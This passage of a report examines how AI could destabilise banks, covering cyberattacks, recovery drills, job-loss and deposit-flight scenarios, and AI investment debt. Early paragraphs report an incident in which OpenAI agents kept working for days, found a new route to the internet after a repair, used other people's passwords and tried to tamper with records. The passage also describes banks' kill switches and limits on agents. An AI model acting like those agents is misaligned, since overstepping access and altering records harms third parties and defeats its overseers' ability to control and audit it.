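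The failed repair is more worrying because it is a real example of agents adapting to their opponents. On 8 July, OpenAI finished rebuilding the service that the agents had overloaded, and the agents found another way to reach the internet the same day. They were not trying to keep the service broken. A bank's engineers could face the same problem with an agent that was only continuing its task.

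But OpenAI didn't understand the problem at first, and it restarted the tests without fixing it. Once it understood, it could stop the agents because they were running on its own computers. A bank under attack from outside could not do this. It could disconnect its systems, which might also stop payments, or try to find out whose agents they were and ask that company to shut them down. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI found the cause on 20 July, so even a cooperative AI company may need several days to find out that its agents are responsible.

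The South Korean thefts worried customers, but there was no known run on any of the 20 firms. This is consistent with the history of runs that began with false news, since the banks had lost data rather than money and customers could still make withdrawals. We should not expect customers to stay as calm if several banks could neither pay nor show that their records were correct.

### Finding the flaws first

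The abilities that help an attacker can also help a bank defend itself. Large American banks took part in early testing of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws, to prepare for attacks by similar systems.

The value of early access depends on how quickly banks can fix the flaws they find. Suppose a bank needs 30 days to test and install a fix for a flaw, while attackers need 60 days to discover the flaw and work out how to use it. The bank finishes 30 days before the attackers are ready. If AI reduces the attackers' time to 5 days, the bank is exposed for 25 days, unless it has a head start of at least that long.

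Software maintainers need a head start too, because a bank can't repair a flaw in other people's software until the maintainer has a fix. In October, security researchers using AI found major flaws in a programming language that runs millions of websites. Maintainers can now fix these flaws, but the announcement also alerted attackers to sites that hadn't installed the fixes. An Anthropic security employee expected things to get much worse before they got better.

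Banks already struggle to keep up with the number of newly discovered flaws, according to Hindustan Times. Rushing repairs is also risky, because each one changes software that works. The release that caused Chase's outage may have had nothing to do with security, but it stopped some customers from using their money for several hours. A bank that installs repairs faster and tests them less could have more such outages.

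Banks are also restricting their own agents, which all the major American banks now use, including in payments. Since the Hugging Face attack, several have limited how long an agent can work and which systems it can access. They are putting passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, so that an agent can't alter the evidence of what it did, and are studying "kill switches" that would disconnect a malfunctioning agent.

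These are sensible responses to what happened in July, when OpenAI's agents worked for days, used other people's passwords and tried to tamper with records. A kill switch is less useful if the bank can't do without the agent, so some banks are testing back-up methods for work such as loan processing and fraud detection. There is no public evidence yet on how well the new limits would work against agents as persistent as OpenAI's.

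South Korean authorities have considered relaxing the rules that separate banks' internal networks from the internet, because the rules make it harder to use AI for defence. Automated defences might have caught the thieves sooner. But the separation may also help keep attackers out of core systems. A bank that gives a defensive AI agent access to those systems also has to be sure the agent will stay within its instructions.

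## Drills and emergency powers: whether a stopped bank could be restarted

If an attacker got into a large bank's core systems, the damage would depend on how quickly the bank could start making payments again. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in October 2026 that banks could no longer assume they would keep attackers out. According to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026), she worries most about waking up to find that an attack has paralysed one of the most important banks. Governments have many ways to help a bank in trouble, but most were designed for banks that are short of money, and a bank under attack may have plenty.

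### Insurance and lending

Deposit insurance pays out only when a bank fails, so a company can't use it to pay Friday's wages while its bank's computers are down. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) asked whether banks needed an equivalent that would give customers access to their money after a cyberattack. Deposit insurance can still calm customers, but if the attack ruins the bank, the insurer normally needs the bank's own records to work out how much to repay each customer.

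Central bank lending works well for banks that are waiting for money from the stopped bank, but it can't restore corrupted records or show who owns what. Suppose a bank holds 100 for two customers, Ann and Ben. One copy of its records shows 70 for Ann and 30 for Ben, and another shows the reverse. If the bank pays each of them the lower figure, it pays out 60 and keeps 40 that belongs to one of them. If it pays each the higher figure, it needs 140. The central bank could lend the missing 40, but the bank would then have to recover 40 from whichever customer it had overpaid. If that customer has spent the money, the loan has only postponed the bank's loss.

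Bad records can also reduce how much a bank can borrow. The example bank from earlier has 10 in reserves, 20 in government bonds and 70 in loans. The central bank records the reserves, and an outside securities depository usually records the bonds, but the details of the loans are mostly in the bank's own systems. If nobody trusts those systems, the central bank may lend only against the bonds, which leaves the bank with about 30 to cover deposits of 80.

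### Halts, closures and reversals

A trading halt can calm a market, but it doesn't help a bank that can't send payments, and it could make things worse for other banks. If the bond market closes, a bank that is short of cash can't sell its bonds and has to borrow against them, so the central bank needs to lend during a halt in that market.

Breeden has raised, as a question for research, the idea of special limits on AI trading, such as circuit breakers or kill switches that would restrict or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of AI agents cause herding. For now, she said, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

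A switch that stopped only the AI traders could widen the gap between sell and buy orders. Suppose investors want to sell 100 shares and buy 80, and AI agents account for 50 of the sales and 60 of the purchases. Stopping the agents would leave 50 shares for sale and buyers for only 20, so the gap would grow from 20 to 30. Halting all trading avoids this problem, and the exchange doesn't have to work out which orders came from AI. But Adrian (2026) points out that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private markets and other markets where trading is not centralised.

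A bank holiday, in which the government temporarily closes all banks, would stop a run and give engineers time to work. It would also stop wage and rent payments at banks that nobody had attacked, which would be hard to justify if only one bank had stopped. If most large banks had already stopped, a holiday would add less disruption, but the government would still have to decide which banks could safely reopen.

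Wrong transactions are easy to reverse if the money is still where the attacker sent it. When both accounts are at the same bank, the bank can correct two entries. But suppose a false payment moves money from Ann's account to a customer of another bank, who spends it at a shop twenty minutes later. Taking the money back would leave the shop with a loss even though it did nothing wrong. Cancelling every payment since the attack began would be quicker than checking each one, but it would also cancel legitimate payments such as wages.

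### Copies of the records

A bank that stores a copy of its records where an attacker can't reach it can restore the last correct version and add the transactions made since. Suppose a customer had 500 when the bank made its last copy at midnight. In the morning, she received wages of 2,000 from an employer at another bank, spent 60 by card and sent 300 to her sister, who uses the same bank. She should now have 2,140.

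The payment system has a record of the customer's wages, and the card network has a record of her card payment of 60. But her transfer of 300 to her sister never left the bank, so no outsider recorded it. If the bank rebuilds the accounts from outside data, the customer will have 2,440, which is 300 too much, and her sister will have 300 too little. A bank therefore needs a separate record of its internal transfers, especially if it is so large that many of its customers pay each other.

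Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site, summarises official advice that payment systems and similar institutions are likely to be the main providers of clean data in such an incident and should prepare for that role. Banks should also have software tested and ready to compare the different records, because nobody could check millions of accounts by hand in a few days.

If an attacker has been changing balances for weeks, the bank has to go back to an older copy. If that copy is a month old, the bank would have to reconstruct a month of payments instead of ten hours.

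The bank also needs clean computers to restore the records on. Breeden asked whether important firms should have to keep a completely separate back-up system, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. (Press reports also use "bare metal" for a separate system kept ready to take over.) Such systems are expensive to build and maintain. Vesti.bg's *Страх от ИИ удар по банките*, relaying a Reuters report, says British authorities plan to work on them with banks rather than impose new requirements.

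Even a perfect copy can restore the flaw that let the attacker in. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has warned that banks have less and less time to repair such flaws. LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026) reports that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, attackers used a flaw on or before the day it became public, compared with about 20% in 2018. A bank might therefore have to restart before repairing the flaw, perhaps with its internet services switched off.

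Another bank could also temporarily take over the stopped bank's basic functions. Breeden cited a Ukrainian programme from 2022 as an example. This would avoid the need to use the damaged computers, but the second bank would still need to know each customer's balance.

### What the tests have covered

Supervisors can test whether a bank keeps attackers out, or they can assume an attack has succeeded and test how the bank recovers. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* describes CBEST, a programme of simulated attacks based on current threats. *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* (Baudino, 2026) explains that tests of this kind run on banks' live systems, while cyber stress tests start after the defences have failed. Most cyber stress tests are discussion exercises, in which staff work through a scenario and explain what they would do.

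In an exercise between January and July 2024, the European Central Bank (ECB) asked 109 banks to imagine that an attack had severely damaged the databases of their core systems. All of them answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. 28 banks also had to actually recover their computer systems, provide evidence that the recovery had worked and let supervisors visit (ECB, 2024).

The banks had response and recovery plans, but the ECB told them to improve their back-ups, their plans for operating after an attack and their checks on outside suppliers, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks* (2024). The ECB's announcement gave no recovery times. Authorities publish very little about these tests because the details could help attackers, so outsiders can't tell how close the 28 banks came to a realistic recovery.

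The ECB's test also examined banks individually. According to Baudino, each bank in this type of test assumes that it alone has been attacked. Even if each of the 28 banks could recover quickly on its own, they might not all be able to do so in the same week, because they would need the same specialists and suppliers.

The test may have helped just by making banks spend more on cyber security. *Disciplining digital risk*, which used confidential data on 109 large banks, found that this investment rose by about 45% after the ECB announced the test.

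Other authorities have tried different scenarios, mostly on paper.

| Exercise | What had gone wrong | How participants took part |
|---|---|---|
| UK sector exercise, 2018 | A long outage at a globally important bank | Simulation |
| UK stress test, 2022 | Corrupted data in retail payments | Discussion |
| UK stress test, 2024 | A suspected, a confirmed and a longer attack on settlement data | Financial modelling and workshops |
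| Danish stress test, published 2024 | Wrong account balances, then at least seven days without a key IT supplier | Discussion in phases |
| UK sector exercise, 2024 | A failure that required the whole sector to shut down and restart | Simulation |

Denmark's test is probably the most useful model for an attack on records. In the scenario, customers first saw wrong amounts entering and leaving their accounts, and the banks had to find out why while deciding whether to keep serving them. Then an attack disabled a supplier of critical IT services. The four banks and three data centres that took part could not assume they could restore the systems themselves.

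The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* reports that in the 2022 test, it was important not only to find another way to make payments while systems were down, but also to reduce the harm from missing payments, for example by giving customers credit. If a customer's wages are late, a bank can let them overdraw by £800 so that their rent is still paid.

In 2024, firms could model an attack well but didn't fully understand how much payment disruption the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee would tolerate, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*. This matters because a bank could protect itself by disconnecting from a payment system and still harm others. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) adds that wholesale payments, the large ones between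 financial firms, may be too specialised to move to another provider.

The British sector exercises involve many more people at once. The 2018 exercise included 29 firms and market infrastructures, according to Data Protection Report's *Bank of England cyber resilience exercise* (2019). By 2022, the exercise lasted two days and involved 50 regulated firms, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 22* (2022). The restart scenario in the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) was the most extreme. The announcement is evidence that people practised a restart, but it gave no results, so it doesn't show whether a restart would work.

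These exercises have only recently included AI. In November 2025, all the banks that Israel supervises discussed a series of attacks in which the attackers might use AI, according to LatestLY's *Israel Tests Banking System with Nationwide Cybersecurity Drill*. In October 2026, the G7 finance ministers agreed to hold exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks* reports that they will use the results to revise their emergency manuals. Possible scenarios include an attack on infrastructure that AI depends on. The G7 exercises will also be discussions and will not attack banks' real systems, according to Dünya's *G7'den bankalara yapay zekâ tatbikatı*.

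The published scenarios don't mention an attacker who watches the recovery and interferes with it. People who attack live systems in tests such as CBEST can adapt, but their job is to find a way in, while recovery tests begin with the damage already done. Combining the two on a bank's live systems would be dangerous because a mistake could damage real accounts, so it would be safer to use a full copy of those systems. Baudino suggests the more modest step of making participants take some decisions live. A second Danish exercise has already done this to test how firms work together.

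### What banks and regulators were preparing in late 2026

Large American banks were planning for the "day after" a catastrophe involving AI. Mills reported in October that the plans covered how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating during a large attack. The plans do not necessarily mean that banks expect such an attack, because the authorities require critical industries to plan for disasters. It was unclear how much the federal government had prepared for a crisis that combined political anger at AI companies with disruption at banks.

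American regulators were asking banks how they limited and monitored AI agents and how they could shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Vesti.bg reports that the regulators were still collecting information and had not set specific requirements. Shutting down a bank's own agent wouldn't undo false entries it had already made.

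European supervisors put more emphasis on recovery. In July, the ECB gave the 110 banks it directly supervises until 31 October to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled threats. InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026) says that the ECB had not planned penalties but would compare the banks' plans and look for shared weaknesses. The ECB also wanted banks to know where they and their suppliers used AI, so that they could switch systems off and on again in a controlled way. According to a Reuters source cited by Vesti.bg, some institutions still had significant gaps.

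Sweden's financial supervisor reviewed 50 firms, including banks, insurers and trading platforms, and found similar weaknesses, such as poor plans for continuity, crises and recovery (Realtid's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*). In Britain, banks had until March 2025 to prove that they could recover from outages within time limits they had set themselves (Zawya's *Bank of England tells banks to speed up recovery from outages*). A bank that can meet its limit after an ordinary fault may still need much longer after an attack, because it has to check that the attacker has gone.

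### A large bank stops paying at 10 a.m.

Suppose a bank with five million customers stops sending payments at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday. For the first few hours, nobody may know whether the cause is an attack or a faulty software update. The central bank can see that money is entering the bank's account but not leaving, and it can warn other banks before they send more.

By evening, the authorities can keep the payment system open late and lend to banks that are short of funds. They have done both in past emergencies. They can also tell the public what has happened, but if they announce that every balance is safe and then discover false entries on Wednesday, people may not believe the next announcement.

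By Friday, the bank may have restored its systems from clean copies. If its records are intact, it can send the delayed payments, starting with the most urgent.

If the records are still in doubt on Friday, the authorities could arrange for other banks to advance each customer up to 500, using the last reliable customer list. The advances would total at most 2.5 billion. If 2% of that went to people who turned out not to have the money, the loss would be 50 million, which a government or a large bank could easily bear. But these payments would be far too small for companies. A firm with 200 employees might need 600,000 for wages alone, so its other lenders would have to lend to it based on its invoices.

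A two-week outage would be twice as long as the minimum in the Danish scenario, and the authorities would probably have to decide whether to keep waiting or close the bank and move its customers elsewhere. A buyer might take the accounts if the government promised to cover any errors in them. Without reasonably good records, an insurer would have to examine claims one by one. Central bank loans to the bank would also become harder to justify, because nobody could show that it was solvent. If the attack had permanently destroyed the records, extra weeks of monitoring and lending would not bring them back. Nagaraj and Lee make a similar argument about irreversible events.

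| Time | Main step if one bank stops | If several large banks stop | If the central bank's settlement system also stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday evening | Lend to banks waiting for money | Still possible, but the loans are much larger | Fails, unless staff can record loans and payments another way |
| Friday | Restore the systems, or have other banks advance cash | Specialists and healthy banks may be too few | Banks can make advances only by trusting each other for longer |
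| After two weeks | Reopen the bank or move its customers | Moving customers fails if no healthy bank can take them | Neither works normally until settlement restarts |

The part of the plan that relies on help from healthy banks becomes the weakest when several banks stop. An attack on the central bank's system does harm sooner, because the central bank lends through that system.

Short failures of such systems have happened without a crisis. A technical fault once stopped the Bank of England from opening its settlement service, which handles about £1 trillion a day, according to Credit Strategy's *Bank of England resolves key payments system outage*. FF News reports that cards and cash machines kept working during an outage of CHAPS, the British system for large payments. Card payments can continue because banks can settle with each other later.

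Debts between banks grow while settlement is stopped. Suppose Bank A's customers send Bank B's customers a net 1 unit every working day, and Bank B has equity of 8 units. After eight working days without settlement, Bank B has in effect lent Bank A an amount equal to all its equity. Bank B might refuse more payments well before then, especially if it thought Bank A was under attack too.

The Bank of England has been planning more ways for banks to connect to its settlement system, according to its *RTGS and CHAPS annual report 2023/24*. These would help if the usual connection failed, but not if an attacker had changed the balances inside the system. The central bank would then be unsure how much money each bank had, just as Ann and Ben's bank was unsure how much its customers had. But it would have far fewer accounts to check than an ordinary bank, and every payment should also appear in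 the records of the banks that sent and received it. If those records were sound, staff could probably work out the correct balances much faster than they could for five million customers.

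## Economic data: gradual disruption by AI through jobs, credit and investment

AI could cause a recession slowly, by taking away people's incomes, making banks' funding more expensive or attracting more borrowed money than AI companies can repay. Restoring a bank's records from back-up copies would not help if its borrowers had lost their jobs. This could happen without a rogue AI, with the technology working as intended, as firms replace staff, customers let AI agents find better interest rates for their savings and investors pay for data centres.

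### A scenario of mass job losses

People who lose well-paid jobs spend less, and some stop repaying their loans. The example bank has loans of 70, equity of 8 and earnings of 1.5 a year. Suppose 5% of its borrowers lose most of their income because of AI, half of them default, and the bank recovers 60% of each bad loan. The bank loses 0.7, or about half a year's earnings. If 30% of its borrowers lose most of their income in the same year, it loses 4.2, and its equity falls to 5.3 after adding the year's earnings.

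The best-known account of how this could happen is fictional. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a blog post by the investment firm Citrini Research, is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its peak. Citrini calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface. According to a summary by the podcast Askwho Casts AI, the post ends by returning to February 2026, when there was still time to prepare.

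The trouble starts with software companies, when coding agents become so good that a business can build its own version of a program it used to rent, or get a discount by threatening to. Software companies lose income, so they dismiss staff and spend part of the savings on AI. Many software companies charge per user, so a customer that dismisses 15% of its staff also cancels 15% of its licences. Meanwhile, consumers' agents compare every price and avoid card fees, which hurts travel sites, insurers, delivery apps and card companies.

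Each firm has good reason to cut staff, but the dismissed workers spend less, so other firms sell less and make cuts too. Citrini says this loop has "no natural brake". It also argues that losing office jobs is unusually damaging, because the best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending. In the scenario, a 2% fall in white-collar employment reduces non-essential spending by 3–4%, and the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

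The first lenders to suffer are private credit funds, which lend to companies without going through banks or the bond market. They have lent heavily to software companies, and in September 2027 one of these, Zendesk, defaults on a $5 billion loan. Investors in the funds can't withdraw their money for years, so there is no run. But some of that money came from life insurers owned by the same investment firms that run the funds. When regulators demand more capital against these loans, the insurers have to raise it or sell assets in a falling market, and a crash follows in November. By June 2028, house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year and lenders are starting to doubt even their safest mortgages, but there is no full mortgage crisis yet.

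### Whether the loop has a brake

American share prices fell in the week after the post appeared. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the reaction to the panic over a 1938 radio drama about a Martian invasion. The fall is evidence that investors were nervous about AI, but it is weak evidence of how likely the scenario is.

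The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that the post ignored the fundamentals of macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). One fundamental question is where the saved wages go. Citrini imagines a company that cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million that employees lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers, who pay builders, engineers and shareholders. The company keeps the other $15 million, which it can pass on to customers as lower prices or to its owners as profit.

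Total spending falls only if the people who receive this money spend less of it than the employees did. That is plausible, since rich shareholders save a lot. But central banks can respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates, and governments can tax the gains, which could slow or stop the loop if they act in time. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, argued in *Think Six Months Ahead* (August 2026) that successful AI would push prices and interest rates down. Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reported that Citrini's co-author Alap Shah has himself called for a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses.

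Lenders can lose money even if total spending holds up. One character in the scenario goes from a $180,000 salary to earning $45,000 as a driver. A chipmaker's profits don't help her bank if she can't pay her mortgage.

The disagreement is largely about whether new jobs will appear quickly enough. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose for the next twenty years. Citrini accepts this history but thinks AI is different because it keeps getting better at the tasks that displaced workers would move into. Slok (2026), in *AI and Financial Stability*, expects job losses to build slowly, one sector at a time, and notes that economies have taken a decade or more to adjust to earlier technologies of this kind. Over a decade, the example bank would earn fifteen units to set against its bad loans, compared with three over Citrini's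 two years.

### What the employment data can show

The American labour market showed no sign of mass layoffs in the summer of 2026. Workers filed 209,000 new claims for unemployment benefit in the week of 8 August, according to Haver Analytics (2026). About 1.8 million people, or 1.2% of insured workers, were already receiving benefits.

In Citrini's scenario, weekly claims don't reach 487,000 until the third quarter of 2027, so the August figure doesn't contradict it. Claims also miss some of the harm AI might do, such as to a graduate who can't find a first job or a manager who moves straight into worse-paid work. They are much better evidence that AI had not yet caused a general collapse in employment than that it had not harmed particular groups.

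Citrini itself did not seem to expect a collapse soon. In its June *Macro Memo*, Citrini (2026) was still "medium-term bullish" on the American economy and shares, although it thought recent employment data made the economy look stronger than it was.

Low layoffs in a growing economy may also be a poor guide to layoffs in the next recession. Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's second most senior official, made this argument in a 2024 speech described in Axios' *How AI could roil the next economic crisis*. She said that firms invest in automation in good times but keep their workers. In a downturn, they dismiss workers to save money and may never hire them back. AI could extend this pattern to skilled office jobs and turn an ordinary downturn into a long crisis.

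Suppose AI could already do the work of 5% of a firm's staff, but the firm keeps everyone because sales are growing. If sales then fall by 3%, it might dismiss 8% of its staff instead of 3%. The dismissals would all come in one bad year even though the technology had spread gradually. Gopinath added that AI trading models not trained on such conditions might all sell risky assets at once, and that AI forecasts could cause supply chain failures. She presented this as a risk, not a prediction.

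Americans had some protection against such a shock in 2026. The Federal Reserve found in May that business and household debt was still falling relative to GDP, according to Orrick's *Fed releases its semiannual Financial Stability Report* (2026). In November, Slok (2026) noted in *The Daily Spark* that many households and firms had locked in low interest rates during the pandemic. A low mortgage payment is easier to keep up after a pay cut. But a large government rescue would be harder to pay for, because the government's annual interest bill had risen from about $500 billion in 2020 to $1.25 trillion.

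### Losing cheap deposits

Banks could also lose income even if all their borrowers keep paying. BTC-ECHO's *Unterschätzte Gefahr durch KI-Agenten* summarised Slok's September 2026 note, "Is an agentic bank run coming?" American checking accounts paid 0.1% on average and savings accounts 0.4%, while some online competitors paid between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 in a checking account could earn $330 to $500 a year by moving it, instead of $10. Most people don't bother to move their money, but an AI agent could do it for them and bring the money back in time to pay the bills.

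Slok wrote that if every household used agents in this way, banks could lose much of the cheap funding they use to make loans, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits*. The $1.6 trillion is held at JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo in deposits that pay no interest. If a quarter of that money cost the three banks 4% a year, they would together pay about $16 billion more annually.

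The main effect would be on a bank's interest margin, the difference between the interest it receives and the interest it pays. Suppose the example bank earns 5% on its 70 of loans and 4% on its 30 of bonds and reserves. It pays 0.1% on its 80 of deposits and 4% on its 12 of other debt. Staff, branches, ordinary loan losses and taxes cost 2.64 a year. When agents move money out, the bank has to replace it at 4%, either by matching competitors' rates or by borrowing.

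| Share of deposits that agents move | None | A quarter | Half | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Interest received | 4.70 | 4.70 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| Interest on cheap deposits | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Interest on replacement funding | 0 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| Interest on other debt | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Interest margin | 4.14 | 3.36 | 2.58 | 1.02 |
| Profit after other costs | 1.50 | 0.72 | −0.06 | −1.62 |

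The bank loses about half its profit if agents move a quarter of its deposits, and all of it if they move half. It has the same amount of funding in every column, so it can still pay everyone. But it has little or no profit to offset bad loans, and it may lend less or charge borrowers more.

Calling this a bank run is a little misleading. World Journal's *AI幫你自動搬錢賺高利息 新型「銀行擠兌」要來了* points out that customers would move their money to earn more interest, whereas in a traditional run they move it because they are afraid of losing it. A customer who waits a week for a better rate on $10,000 loses less than $10, so there is no need to hurry.

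Much of the money would also stay in the banking system. Raisin, a European marketplace for savings accounts, has placed more than $80 billion with over 250 banks, so deposits that leave one bank go to another. Money can also leave banks for investment funds. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* describes the case of Yu'e Bao, a Chinese money market fund into which users had moved $268 billion by 2017. Neither service needed AI agents, and both are evidence that many people will move idle cash once it becomes easy, but also that banks can survive when they do.

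#### How fast deposits might leave

Slok's warning depends on every household using agents, which was far from true in 2026. Meta's assistant Muse, his main example, could read customers' balances through the data network Plaid, but Plaid's announcement did not mention moving money between banks. According to World Journal's *AI協助家庭理財追高利 經濟學家：恐引爆銀行擠兌潮* (2026), about 40% of consumers in a July survey of 4,000 adults had asked AI for financial advice, but asking for advice is a much smaller step than letting an agent control an account. Several large banks were also refusing to let outside agents make transfers.

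Citi expected a gradual shift, slowed by trust and regulation. Realtid's *AI kan ge bankkunden makt över sparräntan* notes that an agent would also have to consider fees, withdrawal terms and whether deposit insurance covered the new account. Analysts at Bank of America thought banks would protect themselves by building their own AI tools, according to Mediafax's *IA ar putea da peste cap sistemul bancar*. Those tools might keep customers from leaving, but the banks would still have to pay them more interest.

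Some investors were already worried. Parkiet's *Agenci AI mogą znajdować klientom lepsze od bankowych depozyty* reported that an index of American bank shares had fallen by about 10% from its August peak, partly because of Muse. Ebrahim Poonawala, an analyst at Bank of America, called the movement of deposits to better-paying accounts a real threat to banks' interest margins.

The threat would shrink if interest rates fell. When competitors pay only 1%, a household that moves $10,000 earns only about $90 more a year. So if Slok is right that successful AI will lower interest rates, that success would also reduce the incentive to move deposits.

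The gradual loss of low-interest deposits is most likely to turn into a sudden run at a bank with hidden losses. The bank in the earlier example, with assets worth 90 and debts of 92, could recover only if its depositors kept accepting a low rate. If AI agents put an end to that low rate, uninsured depositors have good reason to withdraw before others do, and their agents could move the money within minutes.

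### Borrowing to build data centres

Investment in AI was supporting the American economy in 2026, so the economy could suffer if that investment stopped. Slok calculated in November that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to growth of roughly 2% over three quarters. If companies had kept that investment level, growth would have been about 0.7%. If they had cut it as fast as they raised it, the economy would have shrunk by about 0.6%. These figures exaggerate the effect because they include imported chips and equipment, so part of any cut would fall on foreign suppliers.

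Much of the money invested in AI is borrowed. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for data centres and other advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Habertürk's *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* (2026), a summary of the Federal Reserve's November stability report. This was about 31% of all new debt from financially strong companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6% three years earlier. The full amount is hard to measure because some of the lending takes place in private markets.

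Large technology companies also have financial obligations that don't appear as debt on their balance sheets. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reported that, in the second quarter, seven of them had more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contract commitments and nearly $1 trillion in leases that had not yet started. If demand for AI is lower than expected, these companies may have to pay for data centres they no longer need.

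Some of the apparent demand comes from the suppliers themselves. Suppose a chipmaker invests in a start-up, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports that money as sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If the start-up fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. According to *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026), the Federal Reserve thought such arrangements could limit the damage because rich companies would absorb losses that might otherwise reach lenders. But those companies might also have much more to lose than their balance sheets show.

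Share prices are another weakness. In Slok's November figures, the expected annual profits of S&P 500 companies were about 4.5% of their share prices, while bonds from financially strong companies paid about 6%. Investors accepted the lower figure on shares because they expected profits to grow. If they stopped expecting growth and demanded 6% from shares too, prices would fall by a quarter even if profits stayed the same.

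In December 2025, the Bank of England similarly warned that closer links between AI companies and credit markets could turn a fall in share prices into losses on loans. American shares were close to their most expensive since the dot-com bubble by one long-term measure, Elbalad News reported, and the Bank expected more than $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years. The annual cost of insuring $10 million of debt from the software company Oracle had already risen from less than $40,000 to about $120,000 in a few months.

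Officials grew more concerned about technology companies' debt during 2026. In February, Federal Reserve staff were more worried about share prices, according to Ma (2026), in *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*. By November, the Federal Reserve devoted a substantial part of its stability report to the debt and was comparing the boom with the telecoms investment of the late 1990s.

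#### Who would bear the losses

The largest American banks had close to $1 trillion in exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and related businesses, including utilities. Losing a tenth of that, about $100 billion, would wipe out about 5% of the roughly $2 trillion in capital that all American banks had in early 2023. Banks as a group could survive that, though a few might have far more than their share of the loss.

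Slok thinks a reversal would be slower than earlier technology crashes, because pension funds and insurers provide much of the money and don't need it back soon. A pension fund can wait twenty years for a data centre to pay off, but the chips inside may lose their value much sooner. Some technology companies have guaranteed the resale price.

Apollo also has an interest in this argument, since it owns a life insurer and invests in private credit. In Citrini's scenario, such insurers help cause the crash, because regulators force them to raise capital after loans go bad. Slok cites research that insurers tend to steady markets in downturns. The two views are partly compatible, because an insurer can hold a falling asset for years, but only if its regulator and policyholders let it.

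Software loans could provide an early test. Their yields had climbed above 13% by November, which Slok blamed on AI competition and high interest rates. Many are seven-year loans from 2021 and 2022, so borrowers must repay or replace them in 2028 and 2029. A company that pays 7% on a $500 million loan owes $35 million a year in interest. If it refinances at 13%, it owes $65 million, and it may default at that point after years of slow decline. This part of Citrini's chain resembles events already under way, but the later steps, in which insurers sell and safe mortgages go bad, remain hypothetical.

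Investors who have borrowed heavily could also speed up a slow market fall. Borrowing by the largest hedge funds was at its highest since records began in 2013, and Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that a reversal in AI investment could force such investors to sell quickly. Index funds would spread the losses widely, because the ten largest companies made up more than 40% of the S&P 500.

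### Success, failure and rogue AI

The jobs path is most dangerous if AI works extremely well, while the investment path is most dangerous if AI disappoints, so the economy has some protection against suffering both at once. If AI can't replace office workers, they keep their salaries and repay their mortgages even as investors in data centres lose money.

The protection fails if AI becomes both very capable and very cheap. If free models could do most office work on ordinary computers, firms would dismiss staff but have little reason to rent expensive data centres, so workers and investors would both lose. Citrini's scenario does not include this combination because it assumes that the companies supplying AI infrastructure keep growing throughout.

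The valuations of AI companies can crash even if every model follows its instructions. Stronger bank equity and less borrowing would help in that case, but better cyber defences would not.

A rogue AI could still cause such a crash indirectly. Slok lists regulation among the things that could make investors lower their expectations of AI companies. If a rogue AI badly damaged a power grid or a hospital network, governments might order AI companies to stop selling their most capable models. Those companies could struggle to pay for the data centres they had ordered, and builders and chipmakers would lose business. The rogue AI would then have helped to cause a recession without breaking into a bank's systems. A halt of a few weeks would probably do little harm, since construction contracts run for years, but a ban with no end date could make lenders refuse to renew loans.

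## Surveys and official warnings: how likely experts think a crash is

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve reported that 87% of the people it surveyed named AI as a salient risk to the American financial system. The figure is the share of respondents who mentioned AI, not an estimate of how likely a crash is.

### What the Federal Reserve asked

Twice a year, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York ask people in finance what they see as the main risks to financial stability. Respondents include professionals at brokers, banks and investment funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*. *Fed survey* (2025), from the American accountants' association WICPA, describes the risks as possible shocks in the next 12 to 18 months.

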